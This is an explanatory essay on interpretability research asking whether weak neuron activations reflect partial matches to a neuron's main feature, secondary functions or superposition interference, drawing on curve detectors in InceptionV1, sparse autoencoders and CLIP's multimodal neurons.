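# Weak neuron activations: signal or noise?

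## What a neuron's activation is and what counts as weak

An artificial neural network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, combines them, and passes on a single number, its activation. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks usually describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it most. For example, if the pictures that activate a neuron most all contain curves, they call it a curve detector.

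When a neuron responds to an input, its activation is usually a small fraction of its maximum. There are three competing accounts of these weak activations. The first is that they are weaker responses to the neuron's main feature, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve. The second is that the neuron has another function, which is to respond to some class of inputs unrelated to its main feature. The third is that they are interference from other features, which the network stores in directions that overlap with the neuron's own. Which account is right affects how much we can trust a description of the neuron based on the inputs that activate it most.

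### From weighted sum to activation

In its standard form a neuron computes

activation = max(0, w·x − b)

Here x is the list of numbers from the previous layer, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a threshold. The product w·x is the sum of each number times its weight, and w·x − b is the pre-activation. The neuron outputs the pre-activation unchanged if it is positive and zero if it is negative, a function called ReLU. This output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero.

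In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) work through an example with no threshold and inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 outputs 0.67. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a pre-activation of about −3.02 and outputs zero. A neuron with a pre-activation just below zero would also output zero, so it helps to look at pre-activations too.

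Image networks apply the same neuron at every position in a picture, so one picture yields a map of activations. Studies that want one number per picture typically take the map's average or its maximum, and this choice affects which activations count as weak. For a neuron that detects curves, a picture with one crisp curve in a corner has a high maximum but a low average.

### How researchers describe a neuron

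The usual method is to run a large dataset through the network and collect the neuron's top examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly. Feature visualization builds such an input from scratch. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that the procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the activation. Without constraints, it produces high-frequency static that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person, so practitioners add constraints such as jittering or rotating the image slightly between steps. The result is generally one extreme example. With a dataset, researchers can pick images from anywhere in the neuron's activation range, though many look only at the top examples.

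Researchers test a description by giving it a prediction score, which measures how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new inputs. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe each neuron in GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, and then scored the descriptions. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and said these descriptions accounted for most of each neuron's top-activating behaviour, which is only part of its overall behaviour.

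Scores differ a good deal in how they treat the rest of the range. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 studies' evaluation methods into one mathematical framework. Some methods compare predicted and actual activations by correlation, so every activation level affects the score. Others first convert the activations to ones for inputs in some top percentile and zeros for everything else, which removes the difference between a weak activation and none.

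### How often a neuron fires, and how strongly

One of the most closely examined neurons is 3b:379, a curve detector in the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes curve detectors as neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. Across the dataset of photographs researchers ran through the network, the average pre-activation of 3b:379 is about −200, well short of firing. It fires in about 11% of cases. Among those, frequency falls exponentially with strength, so each equal increase in strength cuts the number of cases by the same factor. Strong firing is so rare that it is visible only when the distribution is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

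If a neuron's firing strengths follow an exponential distribution, most firings in a large sample are far weaker than the strongest one. Suppose the fit is exact and the average strength is m. The share of firings stronger than a level x is then e^(−x/m), and the strongest of N firings is roughly m × ln N. So the share of firings above a fraction f of the maximum is about N^(−f). Among a million firings, about 75% are below a tenth of the maximum, 94% are below a fifth, and only about 16 firings reach 80% of it.

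Percentage of maximum is an awkward measure because, by the same formula, the maximum rises as the dataset grows. With a thousand firings, a quarter of them exceed 20% of the maximum, but with a million, only 6% do. The same activation can therefore count as moderate in a small dataset and weak in a large one, even though the neuron hasn't changed.

Not every neuron's activations become rare this quickly as they get stronger. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measured how often labeled neurons activated for images of other things. For the label "faucet and flusher", 79% of unrelated images from Google produced some activation, 38% produced more than 20% of the maximum, 12% more than 40%, and 2% more than 60%. For "cross walk", the figures were 28%, 7%, 1.5% and 0.5%. Both declines are steep, but the faucet neuron has many more mid-range activations than an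 exponential distribution would give. The shape of 3b:379's distribution is therefore a useful example but probably not a general rule.

### Where studies draw the line

Some studies define strong and weak activations as percentages of a neuron's maximum. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) counts an image as a positive example for a neuron if it produces at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, and as a negative example if it produces at most 20%. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) uses 60% and 20% instead, and calls such cutoffs heuristic. Both studies group an input that produces 15% of the maximum with inputs that don't activate the neuron at all.

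Other studies classify activations by rank. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) compares three well-known description methods: MILAN uses a neuron's top 15 images, CLIP-Dissect the top 100, and Network Dissection the top 0.5% of activations across all positions in all images. The cutoff matters even within the upper ranks. An appendix to *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) shows descriptions that fit the top 0.1% of images well but relate only loosely to the quite different concepts in images drawn from the top 1% and 5%.

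These two kinds of cutoff do not match. For example, if a neuron fires in 11% of positions, as 3b:379 does, and has a million firings whose strengths fall off exponentially, then the top 0.5% of all positions are the strongest 1/22 of its firings, and they start at about 22% of its maximum activation. An activation that only just qualifies for Network Dissection's "highest" set is therefore barely above the level at which the concept-induction study would count the neuron as off. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, call the usual high threshold arbitrary and instead sort all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five clusters, from lowest to highest. No cutoff is generally accepted, so a figure about weak activations means little unless the cutoff is stated.

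### A toy neuron

A hypothetical neuron has a threshold of 0.1 and weights of 1.0 on "curve", 0.3 on "fur", and 0.05 on each of many other properties. Each property is present in a picture to a degree between 0 and 1.

| Input | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A full curve (1.0) | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0 | 0.9 |
| A faint curve (0.3) | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Plain fur (1.0) | 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3 | 0.2 |
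| Six unrelated things (1.0 each) | 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last three inputs all give exactly 0.2, about 22% of what a full curve gives, so the number alone can't distinguish them. The faint curve is a partial match to the neuron's feature. The fur is a candidate for a second function. The six unrelated things are interference, each too small to pass the threshold alone. A researcher can tell these cases apart by attribution, which means working out which parts of the input, or which earlier neurons, caused the activation. The next layer receives the same 0.2 each time, but it also receives the activations of all the other neurons, and a fur detector firing at the same time would be strong evidence that fur caused the 0.2.

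The toy example also makes the categories look more distinct than they are. Fur has a weight of 0.3 and the other things each have a weight of 0.05, but no obvious weight separates spillover from function. Whether a response is spillover or function depends at least partly on what later layers do with it.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a real example of this difficulty. It generated images that activate one feature of a vision model to different degrees. Images that strongly activate the feature reliably contain a tennis ball. Those that weakly activate it tend to show green surfaces and line markings, like a court, often with no clear ball. The court could be a weak instance of tennis or a second thing that the feature responds to. The pictures alone are not enough to tell which, and this is only one illustrative case.

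### Several features in one neuron

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features. The standard example, from Olah and colleagues, is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Feature visualization produces eyes and whiskers in one image and shiny bonnets in another, so the neuron is not responding to something that cats and cars share. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the term more strictly: the activations for both concepts must be large, and intervening on them must change related behaviour. The toy neuron's response to fur hardly qualifies under that definition, so a neuron can be classed as having a single meaning while also responding weakly to something else. Even for curve detectors, Olah and colleagues say their evidence does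 not exclude other stimuli that are rare or that cause weaker activations.

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this when each feature is present only rarely. Because of the overlap, one active feature looks like slight activation of others. A threshold can remove small amounts of this interference. In the toy neuron, one or two unrelated things leave the output at zero, but a third raises it above zero. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways.

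A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features stored in a model's activations. It learns to rewrite those activations as a sum of a few units from a very large set. We call these units learned features to distinguish them from the model's own neurons. Training balances accurate reconstruction against keeping few units active. The original design limits the number of active units by penalising the size of their activations. This can cause what Barez and colleagues describe as shrinkage, where a learned feature's activation is low even though the property it represents is plainly present.

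Newer autoencoder designs avoid that penalty and remove small values outright. One of them, JumpReLU, gives each learned feature its own threshold and sets any value below it to zero, regardless of what information that value might have carried. Any non-zero value is therefore already fairly strong. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that in one layer of Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds.

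### Three meanings of "noise"

Calling weak activations noise could mean one of three things: that people can find no pattern in them, that they do not track any one property of the input, or that the network does not use them. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the others. Researchers usually test the third by ablation, which means replacing the activation with zero or its average and checking whether the output changes.

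An activation may track something that people cannot recognise. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information and add that it need not have a natural human description. OpenAI likewise allowed that some GPT-2 neurons could represent single concepts that humans have no words for. If so, a neuron's weakly activating inputs may look like a jumble partly because the researcher has no word for what they share.

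A network may still use an activation even if the inputs that produce it look like a jumble. Oikarinen and Weng ablated the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time, and found that the 10% of images that most activated a neuron accounted for only 31% of its total effect on the network's performance. But they note that in earlier experiments, people quickly became confused when asked to interpret more than the very top of a neuron's activation range.

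The toy neuron shows how an activation can track no single property and still affect the output. Six unrelated things add up to 0.2, and the next layer multiplies that 0.2 by its weights like any other activation. This may change the output, for better or worse. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) provides some evidence of this kind from a real network, where masking lower activations changed predictions about as much as masking the highest ones. The support is only partial, because the paper also identifies some activations as "unspecialized", meaning tied to no specific behaviour, and rates those as less important than the rest.

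People can also see a pattern in a neuron's activations without any sign that the network relies on it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons by intervening on the neurons, and found no evidence that they carried the concepts named in the descriptions. Inaccurate descriptions may partly explain this result. Even among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained, the neurons fired in only 64% of the cases that matched their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases where the neurons fired.

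## The view that a weak activation is a partial match to the same feature

The most detailed case for this view comes from Circuits, a series published in 2020 and 2021 by researchers, most of them at OpenAI, who studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They spent months on the ten curve detectors in an early layer, 3b, including 3b:379. They concluded that when one of these neurons fires weakly, the image generally contains something partly like the curve that activates it strongly, such as a curve that is too flat or slightly rotated, or just a straight edge that runs in the right direction.

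### The purity claim

The Circuits team made four claims about the curve detectors:

- Causality: curves themselves make these neurons fire, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- Generality: the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Family: together, the neurons cover every orientation.
- Purity: the neurons are not polysemantic and have no meaningful secondary function.

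Only the purity claim is mainly about weak activations, and a neuron could satisfy the other claims without being pure. Suppose a neuron fires strongly for curves of every size and colour but also fires at 15% of its maximum for fur. Curves cause its strong activations, and it responds to curves in general, but it has a second function. The team raised this possibility, writing that a neuron might respond weakly both to messy curves and to some other class of image.

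Feature visualization can't rule out that a neuron also responds weakly to a different feature. For the curve detectors, it produced only images of curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. This is good evidence against a second stimulus that excites a neuron about as much as a curve does, but not against one that excites it a tenth as much.

As part of the purity claim, the team argued that edges and angles activate the neurons weakly because of the way the network computes curves, so these responses don't count as a second function. They thought the neurons might still have a second function, but that it would have to be rare. This is a stronger claim than the one in *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues left room for a second function that is common but weak.

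### Images from across the neuron's range

The team randomly sampled images at every level of 3b:379's pre-activation, including levels below zero. The images changed in a regular order.

| Pre-activation | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves with the neuron's preferred shape and orientation |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves: too flat, off-orientation or otherwise defective |
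| Near zero | Straight lines, images with no arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

We would expect this order if the pre-activation measures how well an image matches one particular curve. If weak activations were mostly unrelated to curves, we would have no reason to expect imperfect curves to fall between good curves and straight lines.

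However, each activation is a single number for a whole patch of an image, so we can't tell from it which part of the patch caused the activation. Many of the images that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, and someone who only looked at the images might call it a clock detector. The table also describes typical images. If one weakly activating image in twenty showed fur, a viewer could easily miss it.

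### Labelling images without seeing the activations

To get something they could count, one member of the team labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each activation band 100 units wide, so rare strong activations got as much attention as common weak ones. There were four labels:

- Curve: a curve close to the neuron's preferred orientation that crosses most of the image.
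- Imperfect curve: a similar curve with a significant defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in the middle.
- Unrelated: no curve.
- Opposing curve: a curve more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

The labels separated cleanly along the neuron's activation range, and images that activated it strongly were reliably curves. But many other images that activated the neuron were not even imperfect curves.

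Some of these images are weaker evidence against the purity claim than they seem. A straight edge contains no curve, so it is "unrelated" by these definitions, although the team considers it a partial match. But the "unrelated" label covers every image without a curve, so fifty pictures of fur would get the same label as pictures of fifty different things. The labels therefore could not be used to detect a second function even if there was one.

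If we weight each band by how often it occurs, most of the images labelled as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all, because strong activations are so rare. The team acknowledged that this looked concerning and attributed it at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. Small error rates can have this effect: if one image in 1,000 contains a clear curve and the labeller mistakenly sees curves in 1% of the others, there will be about ten false curves for every real one. But the same errors make the labels a poor guide to what weakly activating images contain, which is the point in dispute. Even when the team gave stronger activations more weight, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

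A small sample can also miss a rare second function. If 50 of the images came from one weak band and none showed fur, fur could still make up as much as about 6% of that band, at 95% confidence. In the idealised neuron with a million firings described earlier, 6% of the firings below a tenth of the maximum is about 45,000, whereas only about 1,000 firings exceed half the maximum. So a second function could be rare among weak activations and still be far more common than strong responses to curves.

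Finally, only one person labelled the images, so we don't know how often two people would agree.

### Looking for the cause of each activation

The team then used attribution to learn why the apparently unrelated images activated the neuron. Multiplying each activation in the previous layer, 3a, by its weight gives its contribution to 3b:379's pre-activation. The team used feature visualization to generate a picture that excites the same 3a neurons in proportion to their contributions.

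For many of the images, these pictures showed subtle curves that the labeller had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, the labeller had started to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. The team concluded that 3b:379 seemed better than a person at detecting curves in these cases.

The purity claim relies heavily on this result, which is the team's main reason for discounting the "unrelated" labels. But the result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main inputs to 3b:379 are earlier curve and line detectors. A picture that combines those inputs will tend to contain curves and lines whatever is in the original image. If a patch of fur weakly activated several early curve detectors, the picture would show faint arcs. We could correctly conclude that those detectors caused the activation, but not whether they had responded to a curve in the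 fur or to something else.

The pictures also don't distinguish features that raised the activation from features that lowered it, because the team used the size of each contribution and ignored its sign. A faint curve in a picture could be one that made the neuron fire less. A more direct test would be to erase the curve from the original image and see whether the activation falls.

### Drawn curves and angles

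Clear curves are rare in photographs, and their orientation and radius aren't labeled, so the team drew its own curves and varied both properties systematically. The best-matching drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Responses weakened as the curve turned away from the neuron's preferred orientation. Changing the radius had less effect. Even a straight edge, in effect a curve with an infinite radius, produced a partial response within a narrow range of orientations.

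Tightly bent curves activated the neuron over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones. The team attributes this to tighter curves turning through more directions. A full circle contains every curve orientation, so some part of it always matches.

The response to edges could mean that the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation, so the team also drew angles. An angle activated the neuron when either of its lines was tangent to the preferred curve, and the activation was strongest when the whole angle most resembled that curve. The team then rounded off the corner in steps, and each rounder version reached a higher activation.

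In a related experiment, the team took photographs that activated one curve detector, rotated them and recorded how the whole family of curve detectors responded. Each neuron's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started. The weak activations at the edges of each bell are clearly responses to curves.

These experiments are strong evidence that imperfect curves cause weak activations, but much weaker evidence that imperfect curves are the usual cause, because the drawings contained only curves, angles and shapes in between. The team acknowledged that they could not draw every possible shape.

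The drawings also showed that activation does not change smoothly with resemblance. Some barely noticeable changes in orientation or curvature shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so a weak activation may sometimes come from a curve that looks almost perfect.

### How the weights produce partial responses

The claim that edges and angles activate curve detectors as a by-product depends on how the network computes curves. It starts with simple edge detectors, which feed line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed the full curve detectors in 3b.

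Olah and colleagues examined the last of these steps. Each curve detector in 3b receives input from a 5 × 5 grid of positions in the previous layer. Its weights from early curve detectors with a similar orientation are positive along an arc shaped like the curve it prefers, so at each point on the arc, a small piece of curve running along the tangent excites the neuron. Its weights from early curve detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along the arc.

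To see why this produces partial responses, suppose a simplified detector has five points along an arc. Each point adds at most 1 for a well-aligned piece of curve or edge and subtracts at most 1 for an opposing piece. The detector's threshold is 2.

| Image | Sum over the five points | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matching curve | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Three-fifths of the curve | 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 1 | 1 |
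| Straight edge along the middle | 0.1 + 0.6 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Opposing curve | −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −5 | −7 | 0 |

A straight edge activates this detector at 13% of its maximum because the edge lines up with the middle of the arc and roughly with the points on either side. The detector has no special weights for straight edges. The order of the rows also matches that of the images the team sampled for 3b:379. In the real network, the earlier detectors also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their own features, so partial responses pass from layer to layer.

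Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compared four curve detectors set 90 degrees apart and found the same arrangement of weights in each, rotated to match the detector's preferred orientation. They chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so other curve detectors may be less tidy.

If this explanation is right, someone who knows the algorithm should be able to build a curve detector without copying the trained weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, with a network of around 50,000 parameters. Their handmade neurons responded to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations approximately as the natural ones did, which is good evidence that the algorithm is enough to produce the graded responses. But the handmade neurons lacked the natural ones' robustness to colour and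 texture. The trained network must therefore contain something that the handmade one lacks, and part of it could be a second function that a comparison on drawn curves would not reveal.

The weights don't rule out other causes of firing either. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in them to suggest another cause, but said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Each curve detector has 6,400 weights, a 5 × 5 grid for each of the 256 neurons in layer 3a. In the previous section's toy neuron, six small weights were enough to produce the same activation as a faint curve. The weights are also slightly approximate, because the researchers obtained them by multiplying two successive steps of the network together and ignoring the ReLU in between.

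### An unexplained response to perpendicular lines

Curve detectors fire slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the markings around the rim of a clock. The Circuits team called this "combing" and found it in curve detectors from many vision models. They offered several explanations without settling on one.

Curve detectors may respond to lines perpendicular to a curve, an effect called combing, because many important curved objects, such as wheels and clocks, have such lines. In that case, combing is arguably part of detecting curves. Or it may be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors out of edge detectors, which perpendicular lines inhibit at an early stage. But the team also suggested that combing might allow the network to use curve detectors to detect fur in some contexts. This second function would conflict with the purity claim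 unless it turned out to be negligible.

### Echoes, double curves and tilted circles

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers, and those in 3b are the cleanest. In the two layers before 3b, curve detectors also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. The team called these responses "echoes", and they are absent in 3b.

An echo could be a partial match, because a curve rotated by 180 degrees bends the opposite way but runs along the same line at its midpoint. An early detector that depended mostly on edges would respond to both curves. The negative weights from opposing curves would then explain why the echoes disappear in 3b.

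*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) suggests a mathematical explanation. The researchers trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder that can represent a feature with a block of several directions instead of one. A single block captured InceptionV1's curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve rotated through a full turn, the block's output traced a closed loop, which the researchers broke down into waves. The wave that repeats once per turn accounted for 59% of the variation, the one that repeats twice for 18%, and the one that repeats three times for 12%.

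A wave that repeats twice per turn has the same value for a curve and for its 180-degree rotation. Fel and colleagues argue that neurons which respond alike to both orientations are reading this wave. A mixture of waves could also produce a weak echo. For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activation at an angle θ from its preferred orientation is

cos θ + 1.5 cos 2θ

This is 2.5 at the preferred orientation, −1.5 at 90 degrees and 0.5 at 180 degrees. The neuron is therefore silent for a curve at right angles, but fires at 20% of its maximum for one that is upside down. With a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the value at 180 degrees is −0.5, so the neuron is silent for the upside-down curve too.

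On this account, each curve detector responds to part of a continuous range of curve orientations. Weak activations then carry useful information, because the relative activations of neighbouring neurons indicate an orientation between their preferred ones. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used an ordinary sparse autoencoder and found features compatible with this account. Some closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. Fel and colleagues interpret these separate features as fragments of a single structure.

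Curves may therefore be an unusually favourable case for the partial-match view. Their orientation and radius vary continuously, so some curves will always nearly match the one a neuron detects. It is less clear what would count as a near match for a neuron that detects a particular word.

Even among curves, a response at another orientation is not always a partial match. Some neurons in 3b respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton found that one of these "double curve" neurons corresponded mainly to three learned features: one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the maximum activation fell for the feature covering both orientations and rose for the two single-curve features. This suggests that the neuron combines two separate features.

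Neuron 4a:406, in the layer after 3b, looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it seemed to have a second function because it also responded at two other angles. When the Circuits team looked at images from the dataset, they found that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and concluded that it was better understood as a detector of tilted circles. A tilted circle looks like an ellipse, whose outline contains curves at several orientations, so responses at more than one angle are not surprising.

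The team presented 4a:406 as an example of how subjective it can be to interpret a neuron. Some neurons may appear to have a second function only because researchers have described the main feature wrongly. But a researcher who is free to revise the description can often find one that also covers the odd responses. One safeguard is to test a prediction that follows only from the new description, for example that a drawn ellipse will activate 4a:406 more strongly than any single curve.

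## The view that a weak activation serves a second function

A network might save space by using one neuron for two functions, such as responding strongly to snow and weakly to dogs. To show this, a researcher has to find a class of inputs that reliably activates the neuron weakly and is unrelated to its main feature. Several studies have found classes that seem to meet the first condition, but it is often unclear whether they meet the second.

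### A neuron for snow and dogs

The example of snow and dogs comes from a real neuron, number 136 in layer 4 of ResNet-50, the last group of layers before the classifier. Oikarinen and Weng say the neuron has two distinct roles, because snow and skiing dominate its high activations while dog-like animals appear at lower ones. Description methods that rely on the examples with the highest activations miss the neuron's response to dogs.

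Oikarinen and Weng averaged the neuron's activation over each picture and divided the range from zero to the maximum into eight equal bands. As evidence, they plotted the share of pictures in each band that belonged to each ImageNet class or to a broader category such as dogs. ImageNet is the set of labelled photographs used to train ResNet-50.

A chart of shares doesn't show how few pictures the upper bands contain. If activations fell off exponentially across ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, the lowest band would hold about 74% of them and the highest band about four pictures. Dogs and their close relatives also make up roughly an eighth of ImageNet's classes, so some would appear even in a random selection of pictures. A band is evidence that the neuron responds to dogs only if their share of it is clearly higher than an eighth.

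A bigger problem is that dogs and snow often appear together. ImageNet gives each picture one label, so it labels a husky standing in snow as a dog and a team of huskies pulling a sled as a sled. Oikarinen and Weng's description of the neuron gives its largest weights to snowmobiles (2.78), skis (2.60) and sleds (1.97). Two photographs of much the same scene could therefore fall on opposite sides of the supposed divide.

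I can see three explanations for the dogs:

- The neuron responds only to snow, and some of the dogs have snow behind them. A dog that fills the frame leaves little room for snow, so the average over the picture is low.
- The neuron responds to huskies even without snow, because huskies are evidence of a snowy scene.
- The neuron responds to dogs in general, including a chihuahua on a sofa.

Only the third would clearly be a second function. The chart can't be used to tell them apart because its labels leave out the background. Comparing dogs in snow with dogs indoors would help, as would checking whether the neuron fires at the positions that show the dog or the snow.

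Oikarinen and Weng found a similar case in another image classifier, where one neuron responds to military ships and aircraft and also to bald eagles. Bald eagles look nothing like ships or aircraft, but they are an American national symbol, so pictures and insignia may well connect them with the military.

Neuron 140, in the same layer as neuron 136, shows why a change of labels between activation bands is not enough to establish a second function. It responds to different kinds of birds at different strengths, and Oikarinen and Weng consider it mostly a single-meaning neuron. Someone who knew the species names but not that they were all birds might conclude that it had several functions.

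### Could the network tell the two levels apart?

After layer 4, ResNet-50 averages each neuron's activations over the picture, multiplies each average by a weight for each class, and adds up the results to get the class scores. If neuron 136 has a positive weight for "snowmobile", a picture of a dog that activates it weakly raises the snowmobile score a little. The same weight applies to weak and strong activations, so a weak one has the same effect on the scores as a strong one, only smaller. Only other neurons, such as dog detectors, can outweigh the unwanted contribution.

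Earlier in a network, later neurons could in principle pick out a band. Suppose three of them receive the same activation a, with thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the next layer combines their outputs as

max(0, a − 0.1) − 2 × max(0, a − 0.2) + max(0, a − 0.3)

This combination is zero when a is below 0.1, rises to 0.1 when a is 0.2, and returns to zero from 0.3 upwards, so it responds to weak activations but not to strong ones. But it takes three neurons to read one band of a fourth, which is a lot for a method meant to save space. It seems more efficient for a network to use the neuron together with others that indicate which of its features is present.

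### People associated with Donald Trump

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to particular people. Every version they examined had one for Donald Trump. This neuron fires for photographs and caricatures of him, and for symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. It fires more weakly for close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

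The researchers labelled about 650 pictures that activated the neuron to different degrees. Over 90% of the pictures with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The researchers also searched for photographs of 11 public figures giving a speech at a microphone, kept those that showed the face clearly, and recorded the neuron's median response to each person. The more closely people would associate a person with Trump, the stronger the response tended to be.

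The pattern continues below zero, with photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags producing negative pre-activations. The top ten image-search results for "black rights" and the top ten for "gay rights" reliably produced values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. The neuron's pre-activation seems to measure how strongly an image is associated with Trump, much as a curve detector's pre-activation measures how closely an image resembles a curve.

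Pence is clearly related to Trump, so the Trump neuron's weak response to him is not a second function as we have defined it. However, Goh and colleagues point out that most people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own and are represented by combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron's weak response helps represent Pence in this way. The same activation can therefore be a weaker response to the neuron's main feature and also help the network with a different task. The two views can both be right, because the partial-match view is about what causes a weak activation and the second-function view is partly about how the network uses it.

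### Flags and faces

Another CLIP neuron changes more sharply between medium and strong activations. The researchers call it an East Africa neuron, although the word that activates it most is "Ghana", the name of a West African country. They labelled more than 400 pictures without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, while medium ones, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity. It was the first neuron they had studied closely with what they called a "distinct regime change" between the two levels.

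They suggest that both kinds of picture could be evidence for the same region. A person's appearance is weak evidence but is present in every picture of people, whereas a flag is strong evidence but rare. This could produce an abrupt change if, for example, activation were proportional to the logarithm of how much more common a feature is in pictures from the region than in other pictures. If a flag were 1,000 times as common and a certain appearance three times as common, the appearance would produce ln 3 / ln 1,000, or about 16%, of the flag's activation. Faces would then fill the band around 16% and flags the top of the range, even though the neuron had only one function.

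This explanation is plausible, but a description based on top examples would still be seriously misleading. Someone who saw only flags and country names would not expect the neuron to respond to people's ethnicity, which matters most if the concern is bias.

### Second roles that depend on other neurons

Some CLIP neurons have second roles that are harder to explain as weaker versions of the first. A neuron that mainly responds to jails helps to represent "persecuted", and one that mainly responds to question marks helps to represent "curious". Goh and colleagues found these roles by identifying which neurons in CLIP's image encoder contribute most to the match with a caption such as "I feel curious". For the emotions they presented in detail, they also raised the top neuron's activation on a blank picture, and the score for the emotion word went up.

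That is good evidence that the network uses these neurons for emotions, but not that it uses only their weak activations. A neuron's role seems to depend on which other neurons it is combined with. For example, "interested" is roughly the question-mark neuron plus a heart neuron, while "inquisitive" is the question-mark neuron plus one for shock.

The researchers also showed CLIP maps of the world and found that some neurons respond weakly to particular regions. A neuron for entrepreneurship responds to California, and one for cold responds to the Arctic. They warn that a neuron could respond weakly to part of a map by accident, and recommend checking that it responds to the same region on several maps and to the names of places there. This test is useful for weak activations in general, because an accidental response to one picture is unlikely to recur for different depictions of the same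 thing.

I think the best candidate for a second function in CLIP is an angel neuron that also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. California has little to do with angels apart from the name of its largest city. The neuron may have responded to the shared word first and later to other depictions of the place. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes several similar cases, such as a neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. It presents these as responses to several concepts, not as separate bands of activation.

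### Associations that top examples hide

*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) uses activations in the middle of a neuron's range to find associations that a classifier learned by accident. The paper studies output neurons, each of which gives the score for one class. The score is high when the classifier favours the class, negative when it does not, and near zero when it is unsure. "Mid-level" activations are the scores near zero.

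In one test, they trained a network to tell drawn squares, ovals and hearts apart. They arranged the training pictures so that squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the version they describe most fully, this pattern held for about 60% of the pictures. The six pictures with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, with no sign that position mattered. But of six random pictures with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere.

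Six pictures is a tiny sample, but the result makes sense. A large, clear square gets a high score wherever it is, so position makes a visible difference only when the evidence from the shape is weaker or points the other way.

They then tried the approach on recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1% of the training pictures showed blond men. They took the pictures with mid-level scores, removed those whose labels looked wrong, and sorted the rest into three clusters. One cluster showed hair between brown and blond, another had problems such as poor lighting, and the third showed blond people with features the classifier associated with men. Clustering all the pictures had not revealed the third group.

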